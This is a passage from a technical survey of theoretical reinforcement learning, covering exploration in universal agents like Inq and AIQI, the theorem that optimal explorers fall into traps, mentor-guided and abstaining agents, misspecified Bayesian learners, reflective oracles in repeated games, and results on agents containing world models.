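### Exploring for information

Thompson sampling finds useful information as a by-product of trying out policies, but other agents look for it directly. The *information gain* of a stretch of experience is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's posterior weights before it to those after it. In the example, trying b once settles the question and gives an expected gain of 0.88 bits, while trying a gives none. Seeking information is better than seeking surprise, because an agent that sought surprise could watch flips of a fair coin forever and learn nothing.

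*BayesExp*, designed by Tor Lattimore, follows the best exploratory policy for its whole effective horizon if that policy's expected information gain is above a threshold. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold gradually falls to zero, but if the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so exploration becomes rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

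Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes Inq, an agent that meets the strong standard when the discount factor is constant. Inq decides at random at each step whether to explore, so Lattimore and Hutter's result about deterministic policies doesn't apply to it.

To see how randomness helps, suppose an agent goes down with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. The probability that it goes down three times in a row starting at step t is then about 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes such runs infinitely often. Yet its chance of going down in the next step tends to zero, even in the middle of a run, and so does its expected loss.

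No fixed schedule of this kind works in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues note that random exploration at a decreasing rate can miss effects that are visible only at ever rarer moments. Inq's probability of exploring therefore depends on how much it expects to learn:

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{1, (η/m) V(m, k)}.

Here m is the length of an exploratory plan (1, 2, 3 and so on), k runs from 0 to m − 1, η is a constant, and V(m, k) is the information the agent could expect from a plan of length m that began k steps ago. For each m, the coefficients of the m terms add up to 1/(m(m+1)). These sums add up to 1 over all m, so the formula never exceeds 1. The terms with k above zero ensure that an agent that has started a promising plan keeps some chance of finishing it.

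Inq's prior has finite entropy, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information. If the expected information gain from an m-step plan exceeded a fixed amount infinitely often, Inq would complete such plans infinitely often and gain an infinite amount. The expected gain therefore tends to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. In the example with action b and η = 0.1, Inq explores with a probability of about 6% at each step until it tries b.

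These agents also differ in what they learn. A Thompson sampler needs accurate predictions for the best policy, but it can stay wrong about actions that wouldn't be worth taking in any environment it considers plausible. According to Cohen and colleagues, the beliefs of BayesExp and Inq become approximately accurate about the effects of all action sequences. This accuracy is limited to the effective horizon and to what the agent can still reach, so neither agent can learn about parts of the environment that became unreachable before it explored them.

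### AIQI: a universal agent without a model

An agent can come close to the strong standard without modelling the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes *AIQI*, an agent that predicts only its *return*, the discounted sum of its future rewards. At each step, AIQI predicts the return for each available action. It takes the action with the highest predicted return with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks an action at random. Unlike the other explorers, it never reduces its exploration rate τ.

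AIQI averages over many return predictors, just as AIXI averages over environments. AIXI sees each perception immediately, but AIQI learns a return only after the rewards that make it up have arrived. It therefore rotates through several mixtures of predictors, so that the return a mixture last predicted is known before that mixture has to predict again.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*, which means that with probability 1 the gap eventually stays at or below about ε. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001. At τ = 0.001, the agent acts at random about once in every thousand steps and never stops doing so. The theorem also requires the agent to compute returns over at least 66 steps, round them to at least 1,000 levels, and use at least 104 mixtures in rotation.

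An agent that accurately predicts its own returns can tell whether a single different action would be better, but not whether a different policy would be. Kim and Lee show that the agent's policy falls short of the best policy by at most γ^L plus the discounted sum of the possible one-step improvements over the next L steps. The agent's predictions must therefore also be accurate after actions it rarely takes, and constant exploration ensures this.

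The guarantee also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's predictors must include the true distribution of its returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's own behaviour, and hence on its predictors. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves use it.

The same proof repairs a result about *Self-AIXI* (2023), an agent that models both its environment and itself and takes the action with the highest predicted value. The original proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee call unjustified. They can prove ε-optimality without those assumptions if Self-AIXI also takes random actions at a small constant rate. Their proof requires the mixture over environments to contain the true environment and the mixture over policies to contain Self-AIXI's own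 policy.

### Curiosity killed the cat

In an environment with traps, the exploration that makes these agents optimal also leads them into the traps. The paper on curiosity describes how one of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

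Cohen and colleagues prove this for any event E, such as the agent's destruction. They call E *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring and, each time, a certain computable plan of k steps would cause E with at least some fixed probability ε. For example, an agent may regularly pass a cliff it could jump off. The situations don't have to be identical.

The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 either E happens or E is accessible only finitely many times.

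1. **The agent tries everything.** Suppose the agent carried out the plan only n times, although the situation kept coming back. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable and produces the same history. When only the last step of the plan is missing, completing it would have a value of 1, but the agent's value stays below 1 by a fixed amount. If this happened infinitely often, the agent would not be asymptotically optimal there. Applying the argument to plans of one step, then two, and so on shows that the agent must carry out every such plan infinitely often.
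2. **One of the attempts succeeds.** Each attempt causes E with probability at least ε, so the chance that E hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, that is less than 1% after 500 attempts, and it tends to zero.

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events that the agent could cause in situations that make up a positive share of its life. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything in the required sense even without the No Heaven assumption. The theorem doesn't directly cover AIQI, which is only ε-optimal. But AIQI has a fixed chance of choosing any given plan at random whenever the situation comes up, so it will also eventually jump off the cliff if it keeps passing it.

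Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated" if destruction stops being accessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose much of its ability to act if it could no longer destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen gives people the capacity to harm themselves. But "incapacitated" is an interpretation, because a fence along the cliff that left the agent free to do everything else would also satisfy the theorem.

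The result depends heavily on how large the class of environments is. The agent has to jump once more because in some computable environment the next jump leads to endless reward. A designer who could rule out such environments would remove this reason to jump. AIXI keeps them in its class but gives them little weight, so it may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable.

In one example, an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Another action either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or gives 0 forever. The second possibility has a prior weight of 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step has an expected value of about 0.59, which is better than never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 without success, the weight of the second possibility rises to about 0.99. The expected value of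 another attempt is then less than 0.46, so the agent should stop, even though it may miss a reward.

Cohen and colleagues say that their theorem in one sense justifies the assumption of ergodicity, because it shows how poor a learner's prospects are without it, but that it also undermines results that rely on ergodicity. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise usually performs only slightly worse if the assumption is slightly wrong, whereas one that assumes every mistake is reversible disregards the mistakes that could destroy it. They compare the alternative to parenting. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows which risks not to take.

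### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, *Mentee*, which never explores on its own. It either acts as AIXI would or lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. Its probability of deferring to the mentor follows Inq's formula, except that the information comes from watching what the mentor does and what happens next.

With probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero, and in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be. The argument again relies on the amount of information to be gained being finite. When the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee can predict the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, so it will notice if the mentor's is better. Instead of ergodicity, Mentee needs a mentor who explores safely, a prior that gives positive probability to the true environment and the mentor's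 actual policy, and a bounded effective horizon.

Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received −30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor, and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the test shows how useful that knowledge is, but not that Mentee explores better on its own.

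Mentee can still enter a trap when it isn't deferring to its mentor, if its model is wrong about an unfamiliar action. Its guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over in Mentee's current situation, and a mentor who takes over in a trap can do no better.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter comparison. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately, so if the agent enters a trap that the mentor avoids, the loss counts in full. The environment is an MDP that may have infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests for help can both grow more slowly than the number of time steps.

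This requires the agent to transfer what it learns between similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in another state at distance d, the resulting harm is at most L·d, for some constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually calls for the same response as a 3.1 mm spot. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones.

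The agent asks for help at random moments and uses the answers to learn to predict the mentor's actions. Before taking a predicted action, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar state that the agent once found unfamiliar. If the nearest such state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor what to do. Otherwise it takes the predicted action, and if the prediction is wrong, the harm is at most L times the threshold.

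Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 wrong predictions in a million steps when states have one dimension. The threshold is 0.001, so the total harm is about 0.03L. The agent asks for help about 32,000 times, or in 3% of steps. With n dimensions, the number of requests grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help in more than half of the first million steps.

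This approach also replaces ergodicity with other assumptions. A mentor must always be available, similar states must call for similar actions, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent learns only what the mentor would do, not the rules of its environment. Because it never uses its rewards, it can't find out if the mentor's policy is poor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor in an MDP with finitely many states, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

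### Doing nothing when in doubt

An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that sees an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned beforehand. Committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing.

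Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive reward for the most familiar input, and that this reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. They also assume that inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. They prove that an agent that always commits in the first round, as standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Caution doesn't help if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose that in a task of T rounds, every input lies at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might then gain 1 point every time or lose almost LT points every time. Testing it once could lose as many points as the whole task could earn, while always abstaining could forgo T points, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret.

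The algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar input, where T is the number of rounds. It divides this region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the data show that committing there is harmful. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so a single mistake causes a loss of roughly 14L at most.

The regret is sublinear for every fixed distribution of inputs, but the bound is only informative for very long tasks. With one-dimensional inputs, and ignoring constants, the part of the bound that covers the trusted region is larger than T, the number of rounds, when T is a million, and about 8% of T when T is a trillion. The agent must also know L, and its choices must not affect which inputs come next. The second condition rules out traps such as a locked door, which would hold the agent however long it lived, so any single loss becomes negligible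 if the task is long enough.

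## When the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses

The guarantees for AIXI, Thompson sampling and most other Bayesian agents require a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives the true environment some weight. If the prior gives it none, no evidence can change that. Evidence still favours some false hypotheses over others, but which ones depends on what the agent does, as it did for learners with too short a memory. What the agent does also depends on what it believes, so its beliefs and actions can keep changing in response to each other.

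### A lamp that works against the bettor

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies a Bayesian agent that repeatedly chooses one of finitely many actions, each of which leads to outcomes with fixed probabilities. Each of the agent's hypotheses gives probabilities for the outcomes of every action, but all the hypotheses may be wrong, in which case economists call the agent's model *misspecified*.

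One of their examples amounts to a game in which the agent bets "on" or "off" on a lamp each round and wins a point if it is right. The lamp comes on with probability 3/4 after a bet on "off" and 1/4 after a bet on "on". The agent is certain that its bets don't affect the lamp, so its hypotheses differ only in θ, the probability that the lamp comes on.

While the agent bets on "off", the lamp comes on in three quarters of rounds, and the agent's estimate of θ rises above one half. The agent then switches to "on", the lamp comes on less often, and the estimate falls back below one half. The agent switches forever, but the share of its bets on "off" converges to one half, and so does its estimate of θ.

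From then on the agent expects to win half its bets, but it wins only a quarter of them. In its history, the lamp comes on three times as often after one bet as after the other, but none of its hypotheses can represent that pattern. Its estimate is the best of those hypotheses because it matches the overall frequency, but the model is not correct even for the history the agent actually experiences. Its predictions diverge from the truth by 0.13 nats in every round. For an agent that gives the truth a prior weight of 2^(−20), the expected total divergence is at most 13.9 nats over all time. This agent passes that total after about 106 rounds.

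### Following the frequency of past actions

Let σ(x) be the share of rounds so far in which the agent took action x. Esponda and colleagues measure how far a hypothesis θ is from the truth by

K(θ, σ) = Σₓ σ(x) · D(x, θ),

where D(x, θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of what follows action x and the probabilities under θ. An action that the agent takes often counts for more, and one that it never takes doesn't count at all.

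After t rounds, the posterior weight of θ is roughly proportional to its prior weight times e^(−t·K(θ, σ)). If one hypothesis is 0.01 nats further from the truth than another, its relative weight falls by a factor of about 22,000 in 1,000 rounds. Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs concentrate on hypotheses whose distance is close to the smallest possible, even if the action frequencies never converge. Their result doesn't guarantee that beliefs concentrate on the closest hypothesis alone, because the difference between its distance and another's may shrink to zero as the frequencies change.

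This result lets them follow the frequencies without tracking beliefs separately. The frequencies roughly determine the beliefs, the beliefs determine the next action, and that action moves the frequencies a little:

new σ = old σ + (latest action − old σ)/(t + 1).

"Latest action" here means the frequencies of an agent that has only ever taken that action. The steps shrink over time, so the frequencies come to follow a smooth curve that always heads toward the action that currently looks best. When the agent's beliefs leave it indifferent between actions, the curve may head in several directions, and Esponda and colleagues use a generalised differential equation to allow for this.

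Suppose someone else places the first 1,000 bets on the lamp, 800 of them on "off". The agent's estimate of θ is then about 0.65, so it bets on "on" until the two bets are equally common, which takes about 600 rounds. If the first 10,000 bets were placed in the same proportions, evening them out would take about 6,000 rounds.

If the action frequencies converge, their limit is an *equilibrium*, a mix of actions in which each action is optimal for some belief over the hypotheses closest to the truth under that mix. For the lamp, the only equilibrium is the even split, and the frequencies always converge to it.

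In another of their examples, with three actions, the frequencies cycle forever. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure if the opponent always makes the same move as the agent. Every round is then a draw, but the agent believes that the opponent picks its moves at random with fixed probabilities. A win would add one point and a loss would subtract two. The agent's estimates of these probabilities are the frequencies of its own past moves. If it has mostly played rock, it expects rock and plays paper, until paper is so common that scissors looks better.

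Each phase lasts as long as all the earlier ones together. If the agent switches to paper at round 1,000, it switches to scissors at about round 2,000 and to rock at about round 4,000. At each switch, the latest move accounts for about 4/7 of all rounds so far, the move before it for about 2/7, and the third for about 1/7. Playing each move a third of the time is an equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows, so the frequencies never settle there. Hutter and Sunehag's theorem for acting learners assumes that the action frequencies converge, which rules out these lengthening phases.

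Beliefs cannot cycle like this if the hypotheses differ only in a single number, as they do for the lamp. Esponda and colleagues prove that such beliefs converge with probability 1 if every mix of actions has a unique closest hypothesis and only finitely many hypotheses can be equilibrium beliefs. The limit can still depend on luck. In one example, the average outcome is 0 after one action and 1 after the other, and the agent again believes that its actions make no difference. It takes the second action only while its estimate of the average is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the estimate falls below 1/3, it then sinks to 0; otherwise it settles at 2/3.

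### Equilibrium in a changing state

The lamp bets are all alike, whereas in an MDP an action also changes the situation the agent will face next. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, define a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* for this case. It consists of a policy and the long-run shares of states and actions that the policy produces, for which some belief meets two conditions:

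1. The policy is optimal in the MDP whose transition probabilities are the averages under that belief, with no further updating.
2. The belief gives weight only to the hypotheses closest to the truth, where each state-action pair counts in proportion to its long-run share.

In one example, a worker is more likely to lose her job when jobs are hard to find, but she doesn't realise this. Much of her searching therefore happens in bad times, so she becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. In another, an investor believes that two shocks are independent when they are positively correlated. She invests more when productivity is low, comes to underestimate productivity, and so invests too little. The direction of the error can be hard to guess. For example, a monopolist who ignores the effect of today's sales on tomorrow's demand does not necessarily set higher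 prices.

If the agent is impatient enough, these equilibria describe the steady states that a learning agent can reach. For a patient agent, Esponda and Pouzo add the condition that it expects to learn nothing more, because an action can look better to an agent with a fixed belief than to one that expects to learn. Suppose a machine has two lamps, and either both will come on or neither will, with equal probability. A ticket wins if the first lamp stays off and the second comes on. An agent that applies its average belief to each lamp separately gives the ticket a 1/4 chance of winning. An agent that updates its beliefs knows that the ticket is worthless, because if the first lamp stays off, the second will too.

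### Why a computable class leaves out its own best players

In the economic examples, a modeller could add the missing hypothesis. That is much harder if the agent shares its environment with other learners, because the true environment then includes learners that are reasoning about the agent.

In the game of matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player cares only about the current round and gives every computable opponent a positive prior weight. If this player's policy were computable, a computable opponent could run it and always win, as in Legg's argument about predictors. But the first player would learn to predict any computable opponent and start winning. This is a contradiction, so the best player for the class of computable opponents is not computable, and another player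 who considers only computable opponents gives it no weight. AIXI has the same problem when it meets another AIXI.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing player to the class of hypotheses doesn't help. If the second player adds the first player's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and so may its own best policy. The first player's hypotheses may not include this new policy, and if the first player adds it, the first player's best policy may change in turn. The players need a class that already contains the best policies for beliefs over that class.

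Some small classes have this property. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or indefinitely, but defects forever once either player has defected. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, its best reply is also in the class. For example, a player who is nearly sure that the other will first defect in round 100 can plan to defect in round 99. But the class leaves out almost all strategies, and both players must know the game.

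A larger class would be valuable because of a theorem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. If Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game all have a grain of truth about each other, their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Later researchers mostly proved that reasonable-looking classes could not meet the grain-of-truth condition.

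### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's 2015 solution is to give all programs access to a *reflective oracle*. A program can query the oracle about whether a program T, given input x, outputs a certain symbol with probability greater than p. T may also query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

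The oracle avoids the paradoxes of self-reference because it can answer at random. For example, a program can query the oracle on whether the program will output "heads" with probability greater than one half, then output "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output "tails", and the answer would be false. If it always said no, that answer would be false too. But if the oracle says yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs "heads" with probability exactly one half, and both answers are allowed.

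Some programs never finish, so the probabilities of their outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle's answers assign the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that every program defines a strategy whose probabilities add up to 1. Another program can find each of these probabilities by querying the oracle repeatedly, halving the range of possible values each time. Ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth.

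With these tools, the best reply to a belief over the class is in the class as well. Suppose a player has two actions, a and b, whose expected values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1. It can write a program that outputs a with probability

½ · (1 + V(a) − V(b))

and ask the oracle whether this is more than one half. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the player takes a. If the values are equal, the oracle's random answer decides, and either action is optimal. Wyeth and colleagues use this argument to show that the class of strategies computable with the oracle contains every computable strategy and also the Bayes-optimal replies to suitable beliefs over the class.

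No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. But some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce successive guesses that converge to the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

### Players who don't know the game

Wyeth and colleagues show that in a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, so their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose each side about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. It happens because the two actions become equally good and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

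Their theorem for unknown games assumes much less. The players need not know the rules, the number of other players or even that other players exist. There are limit-computable strategies such that, in every computable game and for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best reply to the others' strategies tends to 1.

Each player uses a form of Thompson sampling. To each player, the game and the other players together form a single environment. This environment is computable with the oracle because the other players' Thompson sampling strategies are. Each player's prior therefore includes the environment it actually faces, so the earlier result that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean applies to every player. For example, once a player's expected shortfall is 0.001, the probability that it falls short by more than 0.1 is at most 1%.

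The theorem compares a player with the best it can do from its current situation, so traps matter here too. If a Thompson sampler defects once against an opponent that never forgives, it permanently loses the chance to cooperate. Defecting is then a best reply, so the player counts as successful.

### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who only watches the screen and presses buttons. A real agent is *embedded*, meaning it is part of the world it is trying to predict and its computations obey that world's laws.

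The agent of Meulemans and colleagues therefore considers hypotheses about whole *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. It updates their weights after every action and percept. If its prior has a grain of truth about the universe, including the agent itself, its predictions of its whole future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. As with AIXI, the result doesn't need ergodicity. But the grain of truth is harder to secure, because changing the prior changes how the agent acts, and therefore which universe is the true one.

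An agent that can predict its own actions doesn't need to plan far ahead. One version plans only one step ahead and relies on its self-model for everything after that. As the self-model learns that the agent always picks the best next step, its forecasts come to include the improvements from those future choices. Under further assumptions, the agent's behaviour converges to that of an agent with an unlimited planning horizon.

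Because the hypotheses link the agent's actions to the rest of the world, the agent can treat its own choice as evidence about others. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to its opponent being an exact copy of itself and 0.2 to its opponent cooperating half the time. If both hypotheses make the agent's two choices equally likely, cooperating has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7, and defecting has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent that holds its opponent's behaviour fixed would defect, because defecting gets it at least one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does.

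Ortega's imitating agent, by contrast, never treats its own actions as evidence, so that it doesn't become convinced of something merely because it acted as if it were true. Meulemans and colleagues do treat an agent's actions as evidence, because this makes cooperation between similar agents possible and because current AI models are trained to estimate the same kind of conditional probability. Their convergence theorem limits the danger, but only along the sequence of actions and perceptions that actually occurs. Two agents that each believe the other will mirror them may cooperate forever without finding out what would happen if one of them defected. The equilibria that Meulemans and colleagues derive for repeated play are therefore *subjective*, meaning that each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs.

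### AIXI as part of its own history

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to apply its universal prior to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. Joint AIXI's hypotheses are all computable in the same weak sense as AIXI's, but its policy is not, so no hypothesis fully describes the history it produces. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about the actions, so they consider the worst possible action sequence.

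Joint AIXI's predictor can then fail even in a world where each percept repeats the agent's last action, a pattern a person would see at once. If AIXI's usual mixture gives this rule a weight of 2^(−20), the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts never falls below about one in a million, whatever the agent does. Joint AIXI also reweights hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, and for some action sequences the probability it assigns to the correct percepts tends to zero.

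Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 repairs this. They otherwise add up to less because some programs stop producing output, so the predictor always reserves some probability for the sequence ending. With rescaling, the predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. The original predictor's lasting error in the repeating world is therefore about whether another percept will come, not which one. It is unknown whether rescaling also works for random environments, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it.

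### Is a grain of truth a reasonable assumption?

Esponda and colleagues start from the view that the true environment usually isn't among the agent's hypotheses, because the world is complex and people use simple models that leave things out. They also hold that many of people's mistakes persist with experience. The effect of leaving out the true environment depends on how close the best available hypothesis is to it. Solomonoff's mixture can still predict a coin with an uncomputable bias well, because it contains coins with nearly the same bias. The bettor has no hypothesis that close to the truth, so its error per round doesn't shrink.

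Wyeth and Hutter favour a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle because its own policy belongs to the class it learns about. This removes the mismatch in joint AIXI, so there is no reason to treat the agent's actions as adversarial. They say its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. Wyeth and colleagues add that people can reasonably model others as about as capable as themselves, and that limited computing power must end any chain of mutual reasoning at some point. They describe a reflective oracle as one possible model of how the chain ends. Because some of these oracles are limit-computable, they consider it "at least distantly plausible" that people's beliefs about each other have a grain of truth.

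Wyeth and colleagues find it harder to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. Oracles can differ in how they break ties and complete unfinished programs, so a player may give no weight to the strategy of another player who uses a different oracle. They suggest that a shared oracle may make sense for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. An agent that only has to predict itself and a computable environment doesn't need anyone else to share its oracle.

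The equilibrium in matching pennies also depends on the two actions having exactly equal value. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that adding small random real numbers to the payoffs almost always breaks this equality. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. The result of Wyeth and colleagues avoids this problem because it considers only countably many strategies and computable payoffs. This excludes arbitrary real-valued changes and lets the oracle make the values exactly equal.

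## Recent theorems on learned world models

The results so far concern whether a given way of learning leads to a correct model. Some recent work instead assumes an agent that already reaches its goals and examines how much that agent must know about its environment. Other work examines which data allow a learner to recover the true dynamics when it sees only images or other indirect measurements of the state.

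### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal and then acts in a finite, fully observed, communicating MDP without rewards. A simple goal is to reach a certain state eventually, or to be in it at the next step. Longer goals are sequences of such subgoals, and the number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

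The agent can be imperfect. Its *failure rate* is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve. For example, if δ = 0.2 and the best policy reaches a goal 90% of the time, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose an observer can give such an agent any of these goals and see which action it would take first. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can then compute every transition probability p = P(s′ | s, a) with an error of at most

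√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned, except that its policy is deterministic, so it also covers agents that never build an explicit model.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The observer in effect offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a button (action a) when a lamp is off (state s) turns it on with probability 0.8, and that the agent can switch the lamp off again. The observer doesn't know this probability and finds it as follows.

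1. The observer picks a number k and describes a goal with two alternatives. Both require the agent to press the button 100 times, each time with the lamp off. In one alternative the lamp must come on at most k times, and in the other it must come on more than k times.
2. The agent has to commit itself with its first action. Action a counts as choosing "at most k", and some other action b counts as choosing "more than k".
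3. The observer repeats this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the smallest k at which the agent chooses "at most k".
4. The estimate of p is this k divided by 100.

In 100 tries, the lamp comes on at most 79 times with probability 0.44 and at most 80 times with probability 0.54. A perfect agent therefore switches to "at most k" at k = 80, which gives the correct estimate of 0.8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 may choose the less likely alternative only if it is at least 0.8 times as likely as the other. Such an agent can switch at k = 80 or 81, so the estimate is 0.80 or 0.81.

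The goal has a depth of 201, because each try adds two subgoals and the first action adds one. For this depth and failure rate, the general bound is 0.045. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy would need goals with 800 tries to give the same guarantee. The observer needs only the agent's first action in each case, so the agent never has to carry out the tries.

### Why the agent must be able to return

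The communicating assumption ensures that the agent can always return to state s for the next try. The outcomes of the tries are then the only source of uncertainty, and which alternative is better depends only on p.

Without this assumption, the procedure can give a wrong answer even for a perfect agent. Suppose action a is to try a stiff door that opens with probability 0.8, lets the agent through and locks behind it. If a goal requires ten tries from inside the first room, at most one can succeed, and it has to be the last. A perfect agent chooses "more than 0 successes" at k = 0. At k = 1 it chooses "at most 1", because two successes are impossible. It makes the same choices whenever the door's probability of opening is above one half, so the observer estimates that probability as 1/10 in every such case.

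### What the agent can still get wrong

The guarantee limits the absolute error, so it gives little information about rare events. If pressing the button breaks the lamp's switch with probability 0.001, and the agent can repair it, then 100 tries pass without a break about 90% of the time. A perfect agent therefore chooses "at most 0 breaks" straight away, just as it would if a break were impossible. Distinguishing the two cases would take much deeper goals.

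An agent that cares only about the next state needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the goal, but not the probabilities themselves. It would make the same choice between two buttons whether they work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive any bound on a transition probability from such an agent's policy. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal.

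Competence at all goals up to a certain depth is also a much stronger assumption than high reward. An agent with only one goal can have low regret while ignoring actions that are clearly bad for that goal. Under the theorem's assumption, every action in every state is worth taking for some goal, so the agent has to know about all of them. The theorem doesn't show how an agent could become this competent, or whether it plans with the model that its policy contains.

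Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for some of these amounts and for three goal depths.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
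| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the errors were small on average. Beyond depth 50, deeper goals hardly reduced the error. At depth 600, twenty times as much experience reduced it by a factor of five, close to the √20, or about 4.5, expected from counting. Most of the remaining error therefore probably came from the agents' limited data. These agents planned with explicit models built from their experience. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test agents without explicit models.

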